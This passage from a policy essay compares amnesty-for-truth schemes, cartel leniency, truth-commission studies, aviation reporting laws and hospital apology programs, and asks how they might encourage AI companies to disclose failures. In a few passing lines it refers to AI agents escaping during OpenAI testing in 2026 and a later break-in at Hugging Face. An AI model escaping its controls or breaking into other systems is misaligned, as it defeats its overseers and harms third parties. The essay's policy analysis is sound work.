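Few soldiers applied for amnesty. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported that 293 members of the old security forces applied, but only 31 of them for acts committed as soldiers. Only five of those 31 applied for acts outside the country, although the commission concluded that neighboring countries had suffered the most from the security forces' violence. No one from the National Intelligence Service applied. Former generals had advised their men not to apply for foreign operations, because a South African amnesty would not stop another country from prosecuting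 them. The army also sent applications through an office run by its own veterans, which the commission suspected of discouraging applications.

Most applicants from the security forces were "triggerpullers", and few of the politicians they had served supported them. The amnesty therefore revealed a lot about how the Security Branch killed people but much less about the army or the cabinet.

### The cases that prosecutors dropped

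Under the trade, people who refused it or lied were supposed to face trial. The commission gave prosecutors about 300 cases, but very few reached court. In 2002 the government pardoned 33 prisoners, and Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch complained that the committee had refused some of them amnesty. Prosecutors later adopted a policy that would have let them drop cases even when they had enough evidence. The High Court rejected the policy, partly because it reopened the amnesty process, according to Creamer Media (2025).

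Families forced some cases forward. Ahmed Timol, an activist, fell to his death from a police building in 1971, and the police called it suicide. His relatives won a new inquest in 2017, and prosecutors then charged a former policeman, João Rodrigues, with murder. Rodrigues failed to stop the trial but died in 2021 before it began. The judges who ruled against him called for an inquiry into political interference, the Daily Maverick (2026) reports. Ten former members of the truth commission had asked President Cyril Ramaphosa for such an inquiry in 2019, according to Thomas's *Justice Suspended in South Africa*. A review by one of them, the lawyer Dumisa Ntsebeza, found that prosecutors had been swayed from their legal duties, according to Unfinished TRC (2026), a campaign site.

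Ramaphosa finally set up a judicial inquiry in May 2025, as part of settlement talks in a lawsuit by victims' families, according to The Presidency. Its chair, Sisi Khampepe, is a retired Constitutional Court judge who also sat on the Amnesty Committee. She has to establish whether anyone tried to stop the investigations and, if so, who and why, and whether the state should now prosecute them or pay the families damages. Business Report (2025) lists the full terms. She can compel witnesses and documents, and her investigators can search premises with a warrant, according to the Daily Maverick's *Khampepe Commission Connects Old Political Interference to Today's Criminal Justice Crisis* (2026).

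The witnesses contradict each other. Lukhanyo Calata, whose father the security police murdered in 1985, says a deputy justice minister, John Jeffery, told him in 2017 that the lack of prosecutions was part of a "negotiated settlement". Jeffery denies it (allAfrica, *'No Political Decision' to Halt Apartheid Prosecutions*). In October 2026 a former justice minister told the inquiry that she had never ordered a halt to prosecutions (Thamm, 2026, *Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denies instruction to halt post-TRC prosecutions*). Two former presidents, Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma, tried to have Khampepe removed, but the Constitutional Court dismissed their application in August (Thamm, 2026, *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe*). The inquiry, now on its third extension, must finish its work by 31 March 2027 and report by 31 May (SAnews, 2026, *Khampepe Commission term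 extended*).

It is therefore still unproven whether politicians blocked the prosecutions, but the delay has already done much to weaken them. The Daily Maverick reported that the head of the prosecutors' apartheid-crimes unit told the inquiry about missing police files, reluctant suspects and hacked phones. In hindsight, the generals who told their men not to apply for amnesty judged the legal risk correctly.

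### Colombia's sliding scale

Colombia's government made peace in 2016 with the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla army, and the agreement created a court called the Special Jurisdiction for Peace. The court can grant amnesty for rebellion and related political crimes, but not for war crimes or crimes against humanity. People who bear the most responsibility for those receive a sentence that depends on when they tell the truth:

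| Acknowledgement | Usual sanction |
|---|---|
| Full, at the first opportunity | Five to eight years of work that repairs harm, with limits on movement but no prison |
| Late, but before the verdict | Five to eight years in prison |
| None, followed by a conviction | 15 to 20 years in prison |

Suspects in Colombia have less freedom than South Africa's applicants to choose what they confess. The judges collect reports from state bodies and victims' groups, question the suspects and publish detailed findings before each suspect has to accept or dispute the charges. Victims can comment on the suspects' accounts, and at a public hearing they confront those who accept responsibility.

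The court passed its first sentences in September 2025, almost nine years after the peace agreement. Seven former FARC leaders received the maximum non-prison sentence of eight years for a policy of kidnapping that had more than 21,000 victims. Two days later, the court sentenced 12 former soldiers for their part in murdering well over 100 people, whom their battalion had passed off as guerrillas killed in combat. One of the battalion's former commanders, Publio Hernán Mejía, denied responsibility and chose a contested trial, risking up to 20 years in prison.

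Ingrid Betancourt, a former presidential candidate whom the FARC held hostage for more than six years, condemned the guerrilla leaders' sentence as too lenient. But unlike the families in South Africa, she got a conviction. Colombia's scheme is also less risky for the state, because the same court can try a defendant who refuses to talk, using the case it already has against him. The threat of trial therefore does not depend on a separate prosecution service that may stop pursuing cases. It is too early to know whether the state will properly enforce the sanctions.

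### Northern Ireland's rejected immunity

About 3,500 people died in the Northern Ireland conflict between the late 1960s and 1998, and many of the killings remain unsolved. Britain's Conservative government tried conditional immunity in the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act of 2023. A new commission would have had to protect people from prosecution if they described their own part in a crime and the account was true to the best of their knowledge and belief. They would not have had to face the victims' families in public.

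The law also stopped inquests that were unfinished by May 2024 and barred new civil claims, whether or not anyone confessed. Families therefore lost their existing ways of getting information before receiving any in return. Victims' groups, Northern Ireland's main political parties and the Irish government all opposed the law. The two sides in South Africa's conflict had at least agreed to an amnesty, whereas the government in London imposed this one, and its own soldiers stood to benefit.

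Relatives challenged the law, and in February 2024 the High Court in Belfast ruled that the immunity breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to investigate killings and torture properly. The judge also found no evidence that immunity would help reconciliation. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal found further breaches that September. By then a new Labour government had dropped its predecessor's appeal on immunity, and nobody had received immunity under the law.

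In October 2025 the government introduced a replacement, the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill, and MPs approved it in principle the following month. The bill would repeal the immunity scheme, reform the commission and allow some of the halted inquests to resume. Britain and Ireland also plan a separate body that would pass information to families in confidence. Courts could not use what people told this body as evidence, but unlike under the immunity scheme, the police could still build a case against them from other sources.

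Since 1999 a British-Irish commission has taken confidential information about where Northern Ireland's paramilitaries secretly buried their victims, under a law that keeps the information out of criminal trials. Most of the 17 bodies have been found, one of them by a walker who came across it by chance. The commission has an easier task than most investigators, because it needs only one fact from an informant and can check it by digging.

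### The first firm to confess

Competition authorities use the same trade against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. In the United States and the European Union, the first member to report the cartel and cooperate fully can escape the fine altogether. In 2016 the European Commission fined four truck makers €2.93 billion for collusion. A fifth, MAN, avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion because it had reported the others.

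The reward for being first makes silence riskier. Suppose a company would pay a $100 million fine and $30 million in damages if the authorities caught it, but only the damages if it confessed first. If the authorities have a 15 percent chance of finding the cartel on their own, silence costs $19.5 million on average (0.15 × 130), which is less than the $30 million cost of confessing. If there is also a 40 percent chance that another member confesses, the chance of exposure rises to 49 percent (1 − 0.85 × 0.6). Silence then costs almost $64 million on average, so confessing is cheaper. De Kock similarly made silence riskier for his accomplices.

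American prosecutors received about one leniency application a year until 1993, when they made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel they were not yet investigating. Applications later rose to more than one a month. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered jumped after the change and then fell below its old level. This is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, though nobody can count the cartels that remain secret.

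Victims keep more of their right to compensation under this arrangement than they did in South Africa. A company that wins leniency in the United States must still compensate its customers. If it helps them with their lawsuit, it pays for the harm it caused instead of the usual three times that amount.

### What an AI company could trade

These schemes are an analogy for disclosure by an AI company, and the cartel rules are the closest match because they deal with companies and money. Trading leniency for truth seems to work under five conditions, some of which an AI company would meet only in part.

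| Condition | Evidence | An AI company's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Silence is likely to lead to punishment | De Kock's accomplices applied; the army mostly did not | Met after a public break-in, but not for a near miss known only inside the company |
| Someone else may talk first | Cartel members race to confess | Partly met: employees or victims may talk, but rivals usually know little |
| Outsiders can check the account | Colombia's judges investigate before defendants respond | Met only if outsiders get the logs and can run the model |
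| The offer binds everyone who could punish | South African generals feared foreign courts | Not met: states, federal agencies and private plaintiffs can all act separately |
| Victims get something in return | Northern Ireland's families lost remedies in advance | Met if they can still claim compensation |

The first condition is the biggest problem for near misses. OpenAI described the escapes of May 2026 after the July break-in had made its testing a public scandal. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, the company would have had little to gain from a leniency offer, because hardly anyone outside could have discovered the escapes. A law that required companies to report such events and penalized hiding them would give companies more reason to come forward.

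The fourth condition would probably need an act of Congress. Alabama could promise not to sue OpenAI in return for a full account, but California could then use that account in its own case.

Legislators could also use Mahomed's concession that a policeman with a personal amnesty would often talk even if the state still had to pay. An engineer who described the decision to continue testing could receive personal protection while OpenAI remained liable to Hugging Face. The court spared the South African state because a poor country needed the money for schools and clinics, a reason that does not apply to a large AI company. But Mahomed also worried about officials who still depended on their superiors, and engineers are in the same position.

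The company itself should probably get a smaller penalty for confessing, not full immunity. South Africa's amnesty covered a period that had already ended, so nobody could commit a new crime and count on forgiveness. An AI leniency rule would be permanent. Cartel members can't rely on such a rule because another member may confess first, but a company that is the only one involved in a failure could take risks knowing that no other company could confess before it did.

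## Does a record without punishment change anything?

A company that gets a smaller penalty for confessing is still punished. Most truth commissions punished nobody, but their defenders believe that an official account of the facts can still prevent new abuses by changing what soldiers and politicians think they can justify. People who put trials first expect officials to continue the abuses if they go unpunished. Since the late 2000s, political scientists have tested both beliefs by comparing countries, and their results contradict each other.

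### Comparing countries

These researchers record which countries held trials, set up commissions or passed amnesties, then look at how governments treated people afterwards. Many use the Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) scale, whose coders read annual human-rights reports and score each government on killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment. A government gets 2 points for each kind of abuse if the reports mention no cases that year, 1 point for 1 to 49 cases and 0 for 50 or more, so totals run from 0 to 8.

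In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions*, a draft of an article published in 2010, Sikkink and Kim (2009) used this scale to study countries that had recently become democratic, come out of a civil war or gained independence. They counted any arrest, indictment or trial of a state official for abuses as a prosecution, even without a conviction. After controlling for democracy, war, wealth and population, they estimated that prosecuting at least once improved a country's score by 0.16 points at first and about 0.32 after five years, and that a truth commission improved it by 0.19 points at first and 0.43 in the long run.

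The effect grows because a government's behavior in one year depends partly on its behavior the year before. The two commission figures imply that about 56 percent of any change carries over to the next year, so the first year's 0.19 points build up to 0.19 / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.43. In the same model, going from the most authoritarian system to the most democratic one made a difference of 1.12 points.

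Sikkink and Kim included commissions because a commission can shame officials but can't imprison them. If officials feared only prison, commissions should have made no difference. Sikkink and Kim concluded that shame matters too, and that trials and commissions work better together than separately. But their figure for a country with both, 0.35 points, is just the sum of 0.16 and 0.19, so it doesn't show that either one makes the other more effective.

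Olsen, Payne and Reiter reached nearly the opposite conclusion about commissions in *Does Transitional Justice Work?* (2009). Transitional justice refers to the ways a country deals with past abuses after a dictatorship or war. They measured outcomes with a five-level scale of political terror and the democracy ratings of Freedom House, an American research organization. Countries that relied on a truth commission alone ended up with worse scores. Trials alone and amnesties alone made no statistically significant difference, but trials combined with amnesties improved both sets of scores, with or without a commission.

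Their explanation was that trials hold some people accountable while amnesties reassure others who might overthrow the new government. In *The Justice Balance*, Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2010) added that the order can matter. If the old rulers negotiated their exit, an early amnesty can give the courts time to become strong enough to hold trials. This is plausible, but hard to test in Latin America, where only one of the eight transitions with trials had no amnesty.

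Eric Wiebelhaus-Brahm's *Truth Commissions and Transitional Societies* (2010) also found that commissions made human rights worse, but it found no effect on democracy. The harm to human rights was larger when the commission had published its report. However, his case studies of South Africa, El Salvador, Chile and Uganda did not fully agree with his statistics, as he and Stewart acknowledge in *The Quantitative Turn in Transitional Justice Research* (2017).

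Sikkink then worked with Olsen, Payne and Reiter on *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019). The study left out truth commissions. It counted individual trials and amnesty laws, whereas earlier researchers had mostly recorded only whether a country had any. Ten prosecutions were associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points on the CIRI scale, and ten guilty verdicts with about 0.6. Amnesties made no clear difference to state violence, but each was associated with a gain of about 0.14 points on a separate scale of civil and political rights. The team found no evidence that trials and amnesties work better in combination, which had been Olsen, Payne and Reiter's central claim. It also found little sign that prosecutions provoke massacres in the short term, which some critics of trials had feared.

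The newest results are more favorable to commissions. In Open Global Rights' *New trends in transitional justice*, Dancy, Sikkink and two colleagues report that trials, commissions and reparations are all associated with less violent repression in new or struggling democracies. Across 99 countries affected by civil war, commissions did not seem to lower the risk of renewed fighting, while holding ten trials was associated with a risk about 25 percent lower after ten years of peace. Trials were also associated with more political polarization and more restrictions on civil-society groups.

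| Study | Cases | Outcome | Truth commissions | Trials and amnesties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sikkink and Kim | 100 countries, 1980–2004 | State violence | Better | Trials: better |
| Olsen and colleagues | 91 transitions, 1970–2004 | State violence, democracy | Worse if used alone | Better only in combination |
| Wiebelhaus-Brahm | Countries worldwide, 1980–2006 | State violence, civil liberties | Worse for the first, no effect on the second | Not his subject |
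| Dancy and colleagues | 111 transitions in 89 countries, 1970–2010 | State violence, civil and political rights | Not tested | Trials: better for the first; amnesties: better for the second |
| Open Global Rights | New democracies and countries after civil war, 1970–2020 | State violence, renewed war | Better for the first, no effect on the second | Trials: better for both; amnesties: no improvement in either |

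Democracy Paradox's *Guillermo Trejo on Accountability, Impunity, and the Fate of New Democracies* (2026) introduces a book in which Trejo and two co-authors argue that transitional justice prevents criminal wars, the large-scale violence that drug cartels and corrupt security forces can bring to a new democracy.

### Why the results disagree

This is partly because the researchers counted different things. According to Stewart and Wiebelhaus-Brahm, Olsen's team counted 68 truth commissions, while Wiebelhaus-Brahm included 28 in his models. The longer list includes a Uruguayan inquiry into the kidnapping and murder of two legislators and a Brazilian body that mostly processed victims' claims.

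The lists of trials differ just as much. Olsen's team counted a trial only if it ended in a verdict, but included trials of rebels and coup plotters, which gave them 81 countries. Sikkink and Kim included unfinished cases, but only against state officials, which gave them 48. Only 36 countries are on both lists. Milošević and Pinochet both died before a verdict, so only Sikkink and Kim count their prosecutions.

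The choice of countries can also change the answer. James Meernik, Angela Nichols and Kimi King used Sikkink and Kim's definition of a prosecution but studied only countries that had been through civil wars, and found that trials had no effect on human rights. Sikkink and Kim had 16 countries coming out of civil war, while Meernik's team had 82, because its source counted conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths as civil wars. Wiebelhaus-Brahm included countries that had experienced neither war nor a change of regime, and he and Stewart later conceded that this may have diluted his findings. *Introducing the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database* (Dancy, Thoms and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that lets users choose which cases to compare, so critics can now check how far a result depends on the sample.

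Timing is a particular problem for Olsen's team. They compared each country's scores at the transition with its scores five and ten years later. If a government set up a commission in the ninth year, the commission would get the credit or the blame for the change in scores over all ten years.

The hardest problem is that governments do not choose commissions at random. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service at the University of Birmingham, countries that have had a truth commission tend to have more abuses than countries that have not. An army strong enough to block trials may force the government to settle for a commission, and may also be strong enough to keep torturing people. The commission would then look harmful even if it had done some good. Dancy's 2019 team tried to correct for this by matching countries with similar earlier abuses, transitions and courts, but they could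 not match countries on factors that nobody had measured, such as how much a president feared the generals.

A commission may also make a country's score worse by encouraging people to report abuses. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that human-rights monitors have become better at finding abuses and stricter about what they count, which can hide progress. The CIRI scale is also so crude that a government would get no credit for cutting police killings from 5,000 a year to 60.

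The claim that commissions do harm now looks weak, since it came from early studies with disputed lists of cases and newer data point the other way. But this is far from proof that commissions help. All these researchers also compared countries by whether they had a commission, and hardly ever by whether the commission produced a good record or whether anybody believed it.

### Truth-telling in 200 villages

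An experiment can avoid the problem of choice. Sierra Leone's civil war ended in 2002, and in many villages people who had killed or maimed lived next to their victims' families. A local organization called Fambul Tok ran forums where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. Nobody went to prison, and nobody received compensation.

Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016), in *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being*, randomly chose which villages would hold the forums first. The sample covered 200 villages and 2,383 people, according to J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*. Because the choice was random, the forums probably caused later differences between the two groups of villages.

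People in villages that held forums were more forgiving of perpetrators, had larger networks of friends and contributed more to shared projects. They also had more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. In the villages where the researchers measured twice, both the gains and the harm were still there after 31 months.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?*, Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015) asked whether a community can recover only if its members also recover psychologically. Their results suggest that community recovery and psychological recovery can move in opposite directions. This seems to conflict with what survivors told Priscilla Hayner, that they began to recover once they knew every detail. But those survivors were looking for facts, and a villager who already knew who had killed her brother may have gained nothing from hearing it again. An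 average effect can also hide the fact that some people benefited.

The experiment is the best evidence that telling the truth without punishing anyone can change how people treat each other. It can't show whether punishment would have done more, because the comparison villages had no trials. The ceremony it tested was also local, and a national report that most villagers never read might do much less.

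### Who believed the findings

The political scientist James Gibson studied whether South Africans accepted their truth commission's account. For *Overcoming Apartheid* (2004), he surveyed more than 3,700 people in 2000 and 2001. He asked whether they agreed with statements that the commission's work supported, such as that apartheid was a crime against humanity, and with statements that it contradicted, such as that the abuses were the fault of a few evil individuals and not of state institutions.

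Nearly all black respondents and most white respondents agreed that apartheid was a crime against humanity. Yet many people, including a surprising number of black South Africans, also thought the ideas behind apartheid had been basically good. White respondents who accepted more of the commission's account were more reconciled, by which Gibson meant things like respecting people of other races and tolerating political opponents. He found no such link among black respondents.

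Gibson thought the commission's criticism of both sides had helped by making it harder for people to see their own side as blameless. The ANC objected so strongly to its share of the criticism that it went to court in October 1998 to block the report, and lost. But Gibson questioned people after the commission had done most of its work, so he could not show how many had changed their minds because of it. People who were already tolerant may have been more willing to believe the commission.

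He also tested what makes an amnesty tolerable, by giving people different versions of a story about a man who gets amnesty for a killing. They thought the amnesty less unfair if the victim's family received compensation, had a chance to speak or heard a sincere apology. Amélie Godefroidt's findings about victims in Guatemala, Nepal and Northern Ireland fit with this. Her *Can Truth Commissions Heal the Wounds of War?* says commissions should have the power to identify perpetrators and recommend reparations, and warns that a commission without follow-through may leave victims more disillusioned.

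The ICTY convicted and punished dozens of people for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and it had strong evidence for its findings. Even so, people in the region mostly did not believe findings that reflected badly on their own ethnic group, according to opinion surveys that the legal scholar Marko Milanović analyzed in *The Impact of the ICTY on the Former Yugoslavia* (2016). In a 2012 survey, only about one in five Bosnian Serbs said they believed that a crime had taken place at Srebrenica.

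Milanović argued that this was largely because people protect their image of their own group, and because many heard about the trials from politicians and journalists who called the tribunal biased. People tended to judge the tribunal by how it treated their own side. Better evidence would probably not have helped much, since few people read the judgments.

### What makes critics accept a record

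The cases of South Africa and the former Yugoslavia suggest that it matters a good deal who reports the wrongdoing. White South Africans could watch on television as policemen from their own side admitted to murder, because the amnesty required full disclosure. In Chile, four supporters of the military government signed the report that condemned it. Most Serbs heard about Srebrenica from a foreign court, while many of their own leaders denied or excused the crime. Biljana Plavšić, a Serb leader, pleaded guilty but later retracted her admission.

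A record also seems easier to accept if it criticizes everyone who deserves it and lets people agree without condemning themselves. For example, a white South African could accept it in a limited way, saying that apartheid was a crime while still believing that its aims had been decent.

Who held power may explain some of the difference, however. By 2000 white South Africans lived under a government that opposed apartheid and could say so in schools and on public television, while Serbs in Serbia still had leaders of their own. Two countries are too few to separate these explanations.

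ICTJ's *Reports That Transform* (2025), a manual for people who write commission reports, says that everyone judges an inquiry by the quality of its final report. The Yugoslav surveys suggest that readers with something to lose do not always do so. The Auschwitz Institute (2020) found that the quality of a commission as a whole may matter. On a democracy scale from −10 to 10, countries with truth commissions scored 2.93 points higher than those without, and countries whose commissions the institute classed as legitimate scored 5.22 points higher. But democratic countries can also set up legitimate commissions more easily, so the gap does not show which caused which.

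### What carries over to AI

None of these researchers studied AI, so any lesson for it rests on analogy, and the two situations differ in at least six ways.

Sikkink and Kim chose countries in transition partly because their institutions were still changing, and they cite research showing that human-rights law has less effect in stable democracies. An AI company that keeps its managers after a failure is more like a stable democracy than a country in transition.

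*Truth Commissions in Non-Transitional Contexts* describes how governments have begun to use commissions without a change of regime. Canada's commission, for example, investigated the boarding schools where the government and churches had sent Indigenous children, often by force. Both the government and the churches still existed and could resist or cooperate. The commission grew out of a legal settlement with former students, which obliged the government to provide documents. The commission still had to go to court, where a judge ruled in 2013 that the government had to produce relevant records from the national archives. A commission on AI failures would need at least as firm a right to documents.

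Sikkink and Kim expected people who had already committed abuses to fight both trials and truth-telling. They thought deterrence would work mainly on the next generation of officers. At an AI company that keeps operating, the managers whom a report criticizes may also decide whether to follow its recommendations. But unlike Argentina's junta, the company can be asked to improve its procedures. It can fix a model for millions of users with one update, and an investigator can return a few months later to check whether it has.

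Logs can show what an AI agent did second by second, in far more detail than most witnesses to a massacre could remember, but the company can delete or redact them. The Yugoslav surveys also suggest that strong evidence does not persuade people whose identity depends on rejecting it. Few people are as attached to a software company as they are to their nation, so customers and regulators may be easier to convince than Bosnian Serbs were. Employees who have spent years believing that their company is more careful than others could be harder to convince.

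In Sierra Leone, the forums repaired relationships between neighbors. A bereaved family in Lebanon and an engineer in San Francisco have no relationship to repair, so the social gains probably do not carry over, but the psychological harm might. An inquiry that asks parents to describe a child's suicide in public could hurt them without repairing any relationship. Investigators should let families submit written evidence or stay away, and should offer support that continues after the hearing.

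AI failures can recur within months, whereas most of the improvement in Sikkink and Kim's model took about five years to appear. The break-in at Hugging Face came about two months after the escapes that OpenAI saw in late May 2026. By the time a long inquiry reports, the company may also have retired the model. An AI investigation would therefore need to publish urgent findings early, as the NTSB did after the collision near Reagan airport. Fast repetition would at least mean that researchers don't have to wait a decade to see whether a report worked.

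The cross-country researchers measured torture, killings, elections and war. They did not measure whether the same failure happened again or whether anyone built a safer system, so a lower repression score is not evidence that a report would make a chatbot safer.

Tesla offers a small piece of direct evidence. In May 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove under a truck crossing a Florida highway. In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and better detect inattentive drivers. In March 2019, Jeremy Banner died in almost the same way on another Florida highway. In 2020, the board's chairman said that Tesla was the only one of the six that had not formally responded.

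Tesla did strengthen its warnings in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars. By then the federal road-safety regulator, which can order a recall, was investigating the company. That fits the view that a record needs enforcement power behind it. But five of the six carmakers answered the board without the threat of a recall, and the regulator later opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall had gone far enough.

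Researchers could properly test whether a report without punishment makes AI safer if they had access to chatbot logs. If a chatbot's rate of dangerous medical advice fell from one in 50,000 conversations to one in 100,000 after an investigator's report, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 cases instead of 400, a much bigger drop than chance would produce. The drop might still come from a better model that the company released for other reasons, so the researchers would need to compare it with changes at rivals that the report did not cover.

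Until someone does this, the effect sizes from the cross-country studies are no guide to AI. The evidence on belief is more applicable to AI, because people in many settings dismiss unwelcome findings from outsiders. An AI company's engineers and customers will probably find a report more convincing if some of the company's own staff confirm it under their own names, and if the investigators are equally willing to criticize regulators and rival companies.

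The finding that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity may carry over best to AI, since it does not come only from countries that were once dictatorships. Sikkink and Kim note that research on ordinary crime shows the same pattern. In Dancy's 2019 study, guilty verdicts were associated with less state violence regardless of the sentence. This suggests that a moderate fine AI companies can expect every time they hide an escape would do more to support the record than an enormous verdict that one of them might face someday.

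## Does fear of liability keep facts hidden?

A fine for hiding an escape is useful only if companies would otherwise hide some. Advocates of no-blame investigation think fear of lawsuits keeps companies quiet, while people who put liability first answer that companies rarely volunteer damaging facts anyway. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can count unwritten reports, but researchers can compare how many reports people wrote before and after a change in the law. Denmark made an unusually sharp change in 2001.

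### Danish air traffic control

In 1997, Denmark's aviation regulator had to release the contents of safety reports under the country's freedom-of-information law. Aircraft operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator extra information. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007).

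Danish air traffic controllers also feared punishment. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained on prime-time television what stopped them from reporting, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. Parliament then unanimously passed a law that took effect in August 2001. Pilots, controllers, aircraft mechanics and certified airports must now report a long list of events, and can be fined if they don't. In return, nobody may prosecute or discipline them on the basis of a report they file within 72 hours, and breaching their confidentiality is an offense. Like NASA's reporting system, the Danish one does not protect people who report accidents. It also excludes sabotage, substance abuse and gross negligence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

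Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international aviation-safety network. That is 65 times as many, but part of the increase came from a new requirement to report smaller events, such as a failed radio. Reports of two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so a threefold increase is probably a fairer estimate.

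Other people reported more too. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, records a rise of more than 75 percent in flight reports over the first two years. The increase lasted, and by early 2007 the regulator had been receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year.

Because the law both penalized failure to report and protected people who reported honestly, these figures can't show which mattered more. A Dutch case better isolates the effect of fear of prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned their takeoff from Amsterdam in poor visibility when they saw a Boeing 747 under tow on the runway ahead. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Dutch controllers then filed half as many incident reports,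 according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon. The prospect of a trial seems to have been enough to discourage reporting, even without a sentence.

The number of reports also depends on what people are required to report. The Belgian air traffic control company skeyes received 62 percent more reports in 2016 than in 2015, and attributes part of the increase to a European rule that lengthened the list of reportable events.

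### More reports and more safety

Reports make flying safer only if somebody acts on them. In Denmark, reports showed that private pilots kept straying onto runways, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002 aimed at flying clubs, training schools and others. Reported cases among private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to nine in 2006. Pilots were probably making the mistake less often, not just reporting it less, because the total number of reports held up.

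The results were more disappointing in the United States. The FAA promised not to punish air traffic controllers for mistakes they reported, and it received a lot of data. But in 2012 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA was not using the data effectively to improve safety, although a controllers' union official disagreed (Claims Journal, 2012).

Protection can also shelter people who deserve punishment. James Reason, who set out the idea of a just culture, wrote in a foreword to GAIN's guide that the "no-blame" approach had failed to confront people who willfully, and often repeatedly, did dangerous things. But he added that aviation organizations were judging only about 10 percent of the actions behind bad events culpable. If that is right, a rule can deny protection to reckless acts and still cover most of what an investigator needs to know.

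New Zealand's aviation regulator has a policy of passing safety reports to its law-enforcement side only if someone has been reckless, with a few other exceptions. However, the country's aviation law also makes carelessness an offense, and the regulator believes this is why many people hesitate to report. Its promise of leniency is less convincing because the law would allow the regulator to break it.

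### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

A controller fears losing a license or facing a criminal trial, while a company mostly fears having to pay. Hospitals are therefore a better guide to how companies behave, and some have tried admitting mistakes without any new legal protection.

Until 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals typically passed a patient's claim to a defense lawyer. That year they began investigating claims themselves. If they found an error, they admitted it and offered compensation; otherwise, they explained their reasons and fought the claim. By 2003 they were also using employees' reports to look for injuries, so a patient might learn of an error from the hospital before making a claim.

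Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, studied 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. After the program began, new claims fell from 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 hospital discharges and outpatient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000, and the typical time to resolve a claim fell from 16 months to about 11.

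The program may not be the only cause of these results, because malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. The university also insured itself and often took legal responsibility for its doctors' errors, so it could admit fault more easily than a hospital that depends on an outside insurer. Kachalia and colleagues counted claims, not disclosures, so their figures do not show how much more patients learned. The figures do show that an institution can admit errors and still pay less overall, which weakens one of the main arguments for silence.

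Newer evidence is consistent with this. Timothy Lesaca, a psychiatrist, writes that after a Tennessee hospital began a similar program, its claims fell by 42 percent and its defense costs by 58 percent compared with the rest of the state (Lesaca, 2026, *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits*). He also cites a 2026 review which found that such programs either improved hospitals' legal results or left them unchanged, but found little evidence of any effect on patients or safety.

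### Thirty-nine apology laws

Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia tried a simpler approach, passing laws that keep a doctor's apology out of a later malpractice trial. Legislators expected these use limits to lead to more apologies and fewer lawsuits.

*Sorry Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested the effect of apology laws using eight years of data from an insurer that covered 90 percent of the country's physicians in one specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for physicians who regularly performed surgery. Other physicians faced the same number of claims, but each claim was 46 percent more likely to become a lawsuit, according to HealthLeaders, and the average payment rose. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2020) estimated that apology laws raised malpractice insurance premiums by 10 to 16 percent.

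A likely explanation is that patients usually know when an operation has gone wrong, but may not know that a doctor has missed a diagnosis. Such a patient can learn from an apology that she may have a case. Her lawyer cannot quote the apology to the jury, but can request her medical records and hire an expert to find the same error. South Africa's amnesty law barred prosecutors from using such follow-up evidence.

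The finding isn't conclusive, partly because the researchers couldn't observe which doctors had apologized and assumed that the laws led to more apologies (Vanderbilt University, 2017). *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarizes work by Ho and Liu, who found that malpractice payments were 13 percent lower in states with apology laws. Most of the laws protect "I'm sorry this happened" but not "I gave you the wrong dose", and *Evidence Shows Apology Laws Are Largely Ineffective* quotes a report that gives this as the probable reason they failed. Arizona's law also protects statements of responsibility, and more laws like it would allow a better test.

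These studies all measured lawsuits and costs, but not whether patients found out more. Apology laws could therefore have made doctors more open even if they did not reduce litigation.

### Why breached companies avoid written reports

The closest parallel to an AI failure is probably a computer break-in, because the evidence is digital and the company that was careless usually controls it. Companies that suspect a breach increasingly call a lawyer first, according to *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022). The lawyer hires the forensic investigators so that the company can later claim legal privilege over what they find.

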